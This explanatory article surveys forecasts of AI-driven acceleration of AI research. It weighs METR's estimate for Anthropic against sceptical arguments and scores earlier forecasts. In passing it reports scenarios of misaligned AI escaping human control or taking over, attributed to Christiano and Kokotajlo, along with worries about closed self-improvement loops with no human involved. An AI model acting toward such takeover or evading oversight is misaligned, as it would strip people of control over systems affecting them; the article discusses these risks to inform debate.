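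When an event seems to happen despite having less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The team mostly trusted METR's estimate and used several methods to make new forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
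| Growth in the speed-up for each point on the capabilities index continues to rise | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported speed-up continues to grow | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. It comes from the few runs of the August model that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so it relies on extreme cases from a model that its makers think was wrong. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. The other methods are simpler but not independent, since most use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic.

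All the forecasters on the team now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

### How far to trust what staff report

Informal polls of Anthropic's employees support Cotra's estimate of 10. In October, employees reported on Slack, the company's chat system, that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated these polls as very loose evidence.

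People find it hard to estimate how much a tool helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI made them 3 times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the extra work may therefore have been of little use. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Counting output does not solve the problem. Anthropic's engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

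A better approach is to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli calculated that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers 7 times as fast, the company would be better off losing 98% of them, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than losing its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2.

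By Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of computing power slows progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former rate. A labour speed-up of about 1.3 would offset this. Tadepalli estimates that such a speed-up would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The true effect is probably larger, because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, and they work at a different company. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for a forecast to rely on what staff report.

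METR's estimate of the overall pace is less prone to this problem because it is based on benchmark scores, but the share of the acceleration due to AI is less certain.

### More computers for experiments

Anthropic may also have progressed faster because it ran more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argues that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Using Greenblatt's model, he estimates that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

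Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company gains more from each additional computer. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the help from AI, AI's direct share of the acceleration would fall below 50%.

This would weaken the case for an explosion, though the acceleration would still be real and AI would still be the reason for buying the computers. Better software can be copied at once, whereas more computing power requires more chips, buildings and electricity. If each speed-up depends on more of these, their supply will limit how fast one advance can lead to the next.

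Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI in public models during 2026 even though its internal models were apparently weaker. This should have been difficult if the company with the best internal AI were pulling away from the others. Public models are an imperfect guide, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have better unreleased ones.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

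Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge both AI's 80% share and whether the acceleration will continue.

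METR deserves some trust because it took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and openly criticised the redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Even with access to the full evidence, METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

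### One year of faster progress

The acceleration is also recent. METR compared about a year of data with the 19 months before it, so a few unusually good models could account for much of the difference. When Anthropic's Mythos was the main sign of an acceleration, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

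Later models have made that explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. But the models Anthropic has since released internally do not fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

However, AI progress can speed up without AI causing the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that method, and its gains may level off. Showing that AI is now driving progress would require the pace to keep rising as AI improves, without a matching rise in computing power. A single year at a faster but roughly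 steady pace is not enough to show this.

### Christiano's and Patel's new forecasts

Several well-known commentators changed their forecasts in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a series of talks and an interview by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. He is warning about a possibility, not giving a median forecast of superintelligence by late 2027. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030, two decades before the median LEAP expert expects AGI, which is less capable than superintelligence.

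Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's report surprised many people. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected this reaction, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. Several of the new forecasts rely on METR's report, so they are not independent evidence that an explosion is near, and if METR's estimate is too high, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

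## The case for slower and more limited progress

Many people accept that AI is improving quickly but do not expect an intelligence explosion. The most influential version of their case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. Other critics of superintelligence forecasts doubt the more basic premise that AI is a single, increasingly capable technology.

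### Doubts about ability and doubts about speed

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text and supposedly identify criminals from photographs. She writes that grouping them under one name is part of a sales pitch, since it suggests that one technology can do all of this. Bender is right that a good chess program is no evidence of progress on protein folding. Her objection is weaker for language models, because versions of one model, Claude, now write most of Anthropic's code and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

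Other critics distrust the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic came out in the month the company planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence. Both facts justify caution about the estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong.

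The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic admits that AI is improving fast, does not dismiss it as fancy auto-complete, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. What such a sceptic rejects is the "superintelligence perspective", which Williams breaks down into three predictions:

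- Within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and the scale, and that none of them is conclusive. Someone they persuade might expect superintelligence in 2050 instead of 2029. That person would still accept the direction predicted in the superintelligence perspective, but not the speed.

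### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, "We're not AI skeptics," and added that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Their thesis concerns the steps between a new ability and its effect on society. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, based on the essay, illustrate these steps with software. Researchers develop language models, and companies turn them into products such as AI code editors. Then a few individuals make simple apps for themselves, and much later people may get used to software tailored to each of them.

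Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so people have many opportunities to influence the result. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, even if an AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors still need time to see how it affects patients.

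In 2025 the pair wrote that this reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more guarded in his Seoul talk. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. Believers predict such a discontinuity, and if the framework applies only until one occurs, sceptics need separate arguments that none will.

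*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this is no reason to conclude AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. They present their picture as the median outcome but give no probabilities, so it is hard to compare with a forecast such as Kokotajlo's.

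### Low starting odds

Williams doubts the superintelligence perspective partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. It predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years. Its predictions also depend on one another, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to the automation of AI research within a few years, 60% to superintelligence soon afterwards if that happens, and 60% to a rapid transformation if both happen. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

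But a low starting probability can rise quickly. Suppose a sceptic gave the sequence a 2% chance at the start of 2025, or odds of 2 to 98. If the events since then were 20 times as likely in a world heading for superintelligence as in any other, the odds become 40 to 98, or a probability of 29%. If they were only twice as likely, the probability is about 4%. Two people who start with the same doubts can therefore watch the same two years of progress and reach very different probabilities, because they disagree about how surprising that progress would be if no intelligence explosion were coming.

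AI proofs of famous theorems should surprise anyone who thought AI could only retrieve what people had already written. They should surprise Narayanan and Kapoor less, since they expected AI to become far more capable. A speed-up in AI research caused by AI is better evidence for those who forecast superintelligence, because it is the mechanism they predicted, but it is also the hardest evidence to measure.

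Williams concedes that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour the believers over many of their critics. He also thinks sceptics must allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Even a small risk can justify caution, since few people would board a plane with a 4% chance of crashing.

### One quantity or many abilities

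Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The word "superintelligence" can suggest that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, and that AI will pass the human level and keep improving. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate abilities, AI could make great progress in some without improving in the rest.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) fully accepts that within a few years AI will be better than any person at the engineering needed to run large computations across many chips. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". Lambert suspects that industry researchers expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs because they see it improving so fast at this engineering. He thinks good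 ideas will become more valuable as execution becomes easier.

Superintelligence could be possible even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. One decathlete can beat another in all ten events, even though the events test different abilities. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far ahead of humans in virtually every domain, and an AI could get there one domain at a time. The practical question is how far progress in one domain spreads to others.

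Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that progress in one area of AI spreads widely to others. He accepts that today's AI is narrow and worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but it can't be his video editor. Yet it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did, because methods invented for one purpose have worked for others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also generates images well. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. Patel expects an AI that excels at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would produce systems about as general as people.

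History supports only part of this. Gains have spread, but very unevenly. After the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, models could produce famous proofs but still couldn't edit a podcast. Another jump of the same size might close that gap, or it might make models even better at mathematics but still unable to edit. However, Patel's argument weakens Lambert's. If the next advance comparable to the transformer is the kind of idea that comes from trying many designs, cheap experiments should help someone find it.

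### The part that stays slow

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, in 0.8 days. If the other 20 days of work take as long as before, the project takes 20.8 days, for an overall speed-up of 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

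The obvious reply is that AI may learn to do the remaining 20% too. The same calculation shows how much difference this would make.

| Share of the work made 100 times faster | Time left from 100 days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| 95% | 5.95 days | 17 times |
| 99% | 1.99 days | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. Automating the first 80% of research makes it about five times as fast, and going from 80% to 99% makes it ten times faster again. Both sides should therefore expect a modest speed-up today, and it isn't evidence of whether the last few per cent can be automated. Even a 4.8-fold speed-up is not slow by ordinary standards, since ten years of progress would take 25 months. The calculation also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In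 practice they would probably do more of the tasks that had been sped up, such as analysing each experiment more thoroughly so that they could run fewer of them.

Much therefore depends on what the slow part is. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan predicts that people will hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. They will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He was commenting on a chart in which Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Readers took it as a sign of an approaching explosion. Narayanan objects that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that an automated process need not produce faster progress, let alone an explosion.

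Narayanan draws his evidence from software engineering. A year earlier, many people hoped or feared that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users benefit. He also cites what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole slows down by most measures. He argues that AI could make this worse because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

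METR's findings at Anthropic are the best evidence against this precedent. They suggest that AI is speeding up the company's progress on well-specified tasks, not just its coding. But the AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is much closer to "moderately faster" than to an explosion, so Narayanan could accept it without giving up his main point.

### Computing power and data

Even if AI takes over all the thinking, experiments will still need computers. The self-improvement models discussed earlier show why a fixed supply of computers could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

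If every improvement in AI led to a further improvement a fifth as large, a gain of 10 points would bring another 2, then 0.4, then 0.08, and the total would never pass 12.5. If each gain instead led to another just as large, the gains would not die out.

Naam published his estimate on September 27, arguing in part that there were no signs of acceleration. METR reported a sign of acceleration less than six weeks later. Its figures do not directly measure the strength of the loop, so the gap he described may still exist, but he would need to recalculate it. Naam wrote that better data was needed and that he might join the long list of forecasters who have underestimated AI.

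A shortage of good data could be another limit. One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into something a machine can measure and pursue without cheating. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

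Most of the improvement in data came from new ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other subject, so an AI that could replace them could presumably do it too. The importance of better data therefore supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. However, the comparison covers only pre-training. It is weak evidence about skills such as managing a building site, where few people write down what they know and a mistake may take months to show.

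### What the adoption figures can show

Narayanan and Kapoor place the slowest steps in AI's spread through the economy outside the laboratory. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they mention the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In 2026 adoption has indeed been slower than progress in the models. Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies in its survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share was flat.

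Both figures are harder to interpret than they sound. A count of businesses gives a café the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees, and a business counts as a user whether it relies on AI all day or occasionally drafts an email with it. Asking about "any effect" on profit includes tiny effects, and can also miss real benefits, because competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

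The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, that new abilities do not transform businesses by themselves. AI became much more capable during 2026 without a matching jump in the share of companies whose profits it affected. This is evidence against the expectation that each new model would reshape the economy within months.

Adoption surveys provide almost no evidence about future AI capability. They don't distinguish between a firm that ignores AI because it is unreliable and one that hasn't had time to reorganise its work. The companies that matter most for an intelligence explosion are a handful of AI developers that use their own models as soon as they work. These developers could automate their research while three-quarters of businesses used no AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion can also argue that adoption is slow partly because present tools require people to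 rearrange their work. An AI that could do a whole job might be easier to adopt, much as hiring an accountant is easier than learning to use accounting software.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without changing how an organisation works. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in May 2026 in a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their economic argument, citing average growth and unemployment below 5%, but wanted "extraordinary" government action against AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to restrictions on what AI companies may release. They think drastic restrictions could do more harm than good if AI is a normal technology.

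### Erdil and Kokotajlo

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, presents a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10–20% over the next three years.

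Erdil traces the gap to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. For an intelligence explosion, these gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude, and they might deliver about ten years of progress in six months. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Once it is, he expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

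The two men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that is not. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely. His median for full automation is 2040, so he is a sceptic only in comparison with Kokotajlo. The median LEAP expert gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and AGI is a lower standard than outperforming every human expert. Erdil's expectations seem to have moved earlier, since the opening chapter of a previous interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". The two forecasts may not concern the same event, however.

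Erdil and Kokotajlo differ more about what to do. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, presumably for the reason given in the episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". Kokotajlo believes that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. He explains his detailed proposal for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in an interview listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. Both think that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right, and that if superintelligence requires a global treaty, it is a mistake to antagonise China now.

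Forecast dates explain only some of this difference, since someone could accept Kokotajlo's dates and fear the result much less than he does. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice.

A sceptic can also want limits on self-improvement. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people able to oversee the research. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with nobody involved, is a much better target for regulation than superintelligence or how much computing power a developer uses. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that safety debates should centre on an explosion. He had already written, when introducing Naam's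 article in September, that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened in 2027.

The coming year should at least test Erdil's expectations against Kokotajlo's. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If AI achieves only what Erdil expects, Kokotajlo should move some way towards Erdil's view, though he would not be refuted, because he allows that automated AI research may not come until 2028 or 2029.

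## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many older forecasts can already be checked, although it is too early to score Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for the end of 2027. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while well-known people in the AI industry have often given dates that proved too early.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Over four stages, they revised their forecasts as they argued with teammates and wrote up their reasons. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

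Among the participants, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. The experts who specialised in AI gave 8.6%. According to Gizmodo, experts expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. In its announcement at the time, quoted by Willison, OpenAI called its gold-medal model experimental and said it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

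A Brier score measures how bad such a miss is by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a 50% guess always scores 0.25. On this question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, both much worse than a 50% guess.

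If AI had failed to win gold, a forecast of 2.3% would have scored 0.0005 and a forecast of 8.6% would have scored 0.007. Answering 2.3% instead of 8.6% could therefore have improved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.01 if AI failed, or worsened it by about 0.12 if AI won. The lower answer was the better choice only if the true chance of gold was below about 5.5%.

A forecaster can reason well and still get one bad score, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the same kind of error on three other AI questions, which were about results on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

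| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results in the table together, so the forecasting mistakes are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

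Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall across the 38 questions that had resolved. On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. For example, superforecasters thought machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

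The organisers wanted to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. They divided participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither worried nor unworried participants can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. However, only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so the comparison could have missed a real connection.

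Participants' long-range forecasts were not very consistent either. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, on a strict definition that required cheap AI able to fully replace human labour. They gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the AI experts gave 9%, though only five answered.

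### Older forecasts missed in both directions

Earlier evidence that superforecasters were too cautious about AI came from contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Superforecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores by the widest margin. They did so again in the second year, after seeing how wrong they had been, although machine-learning researchers had improved by then.

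Before 2021, forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the dates that AI researchers predicted for milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and finds that six were too early and six too late. The researchers were badly wrong about only one milestone, because they had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the check. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. It was reasonable for forecasters to learn from that record to distrust excitement about AI, but the lesson stopped working just as they were applying it.

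### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the 421 forecasters as fairly junior and unusually confident about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Some answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised several of the starting scores.

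| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
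| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted test scores well overall, though they clearly underestimated the Cybench score and modestly overestimated the SWE-bench score. Revenue surprised them most, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

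These forecasters were more excited about AI than almost anyone, but they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned. They also expected public concern about AI to grow much more than it did. People who follow AI closely may find it hard to imagine how little most others think about it.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

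Todd included his own mistakes. As a LEAP panellist in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then. He did better on METR's time horizons, which have also grown faster than most of the panel expected.

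He blames two errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he placed many forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misread low scores. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months is only 8% after a year, which looks like slow progress, but it reaches 32% after two years and 64% six months later. Someone who expects it to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will forecast far too low.

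Revenue again grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July. Measured progress has generally lagged behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but even that scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company at an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's figure was around $65 billion. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year. He was right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

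The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median researcher expected.

Todd chose which forecasts to evaluate, and test scores and revenue are where AI has done best. A similar review of household robots or self-driving cars might have found more people who expected too much.

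### Predictions by sceptics and company leaders

Critics have said several times that progress was about to stall. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in Nautilus that deep learning was hitting a wall. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and progress then accelerated, though his complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming advances in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called this prediction "pure fantasy".

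Marcus has done better with more specific predictions. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks, including writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The LessWrong contributor jessicata, who collects and grades predictions about AI, judged him correct.

Another sceptic put money on a crash. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set out the terms (this Marcus is not Gary Marcus). Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three things happen by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000:

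- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both began 2025 with annualised revenue well above these limits and have grown greatly since, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Remmelt may not have been confident of a crash, however, because at those odds the bet was worth making for anyone who thought the chance of one was above one in six.

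The well-known forecaster Nate Silver probably overestimated how long AI would take to match the best human forecasters. He expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably reached that level on one test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In another contest, ten professional forecasters still scored slightly higher than the ten best AI systems, but the margin could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

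Some industry leaders have instead expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". He now says it has arrived. But if "at anything" means at every task, systems that still miscount objects in pictures do not meet his definition, and less than a month remains for his 2026 forecast to come true.

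In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata judged that this had not come true by September 2025. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so he seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

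Anthropic's most ambitious date for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, has now arrived. In 2025 the company said it expected AI by then to match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis meets that standard in mathematics, but meeting it in most disciplines would take much more.

jessicata found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, which seems to contradict Todd. The two reviews cover different people. A person who expects nothing dramatic next year rarely announces it, so collections of striking public statements contain too many optimists, as jessicata points out. Surveys also record the views of people who would never have posted a prediction. Todd's review also runs to October 2026, and several of the biggest surprises came that year.

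### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story that was the forerunner of *AI 2027*. A LessWrong review, *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025), judged 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct. The share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The reviewer spent only about an hour grading them and relied mostly on intuition. Predictions about technology seemed more accurate than those about society, and AI's abilities had generally grown faster than in the story.

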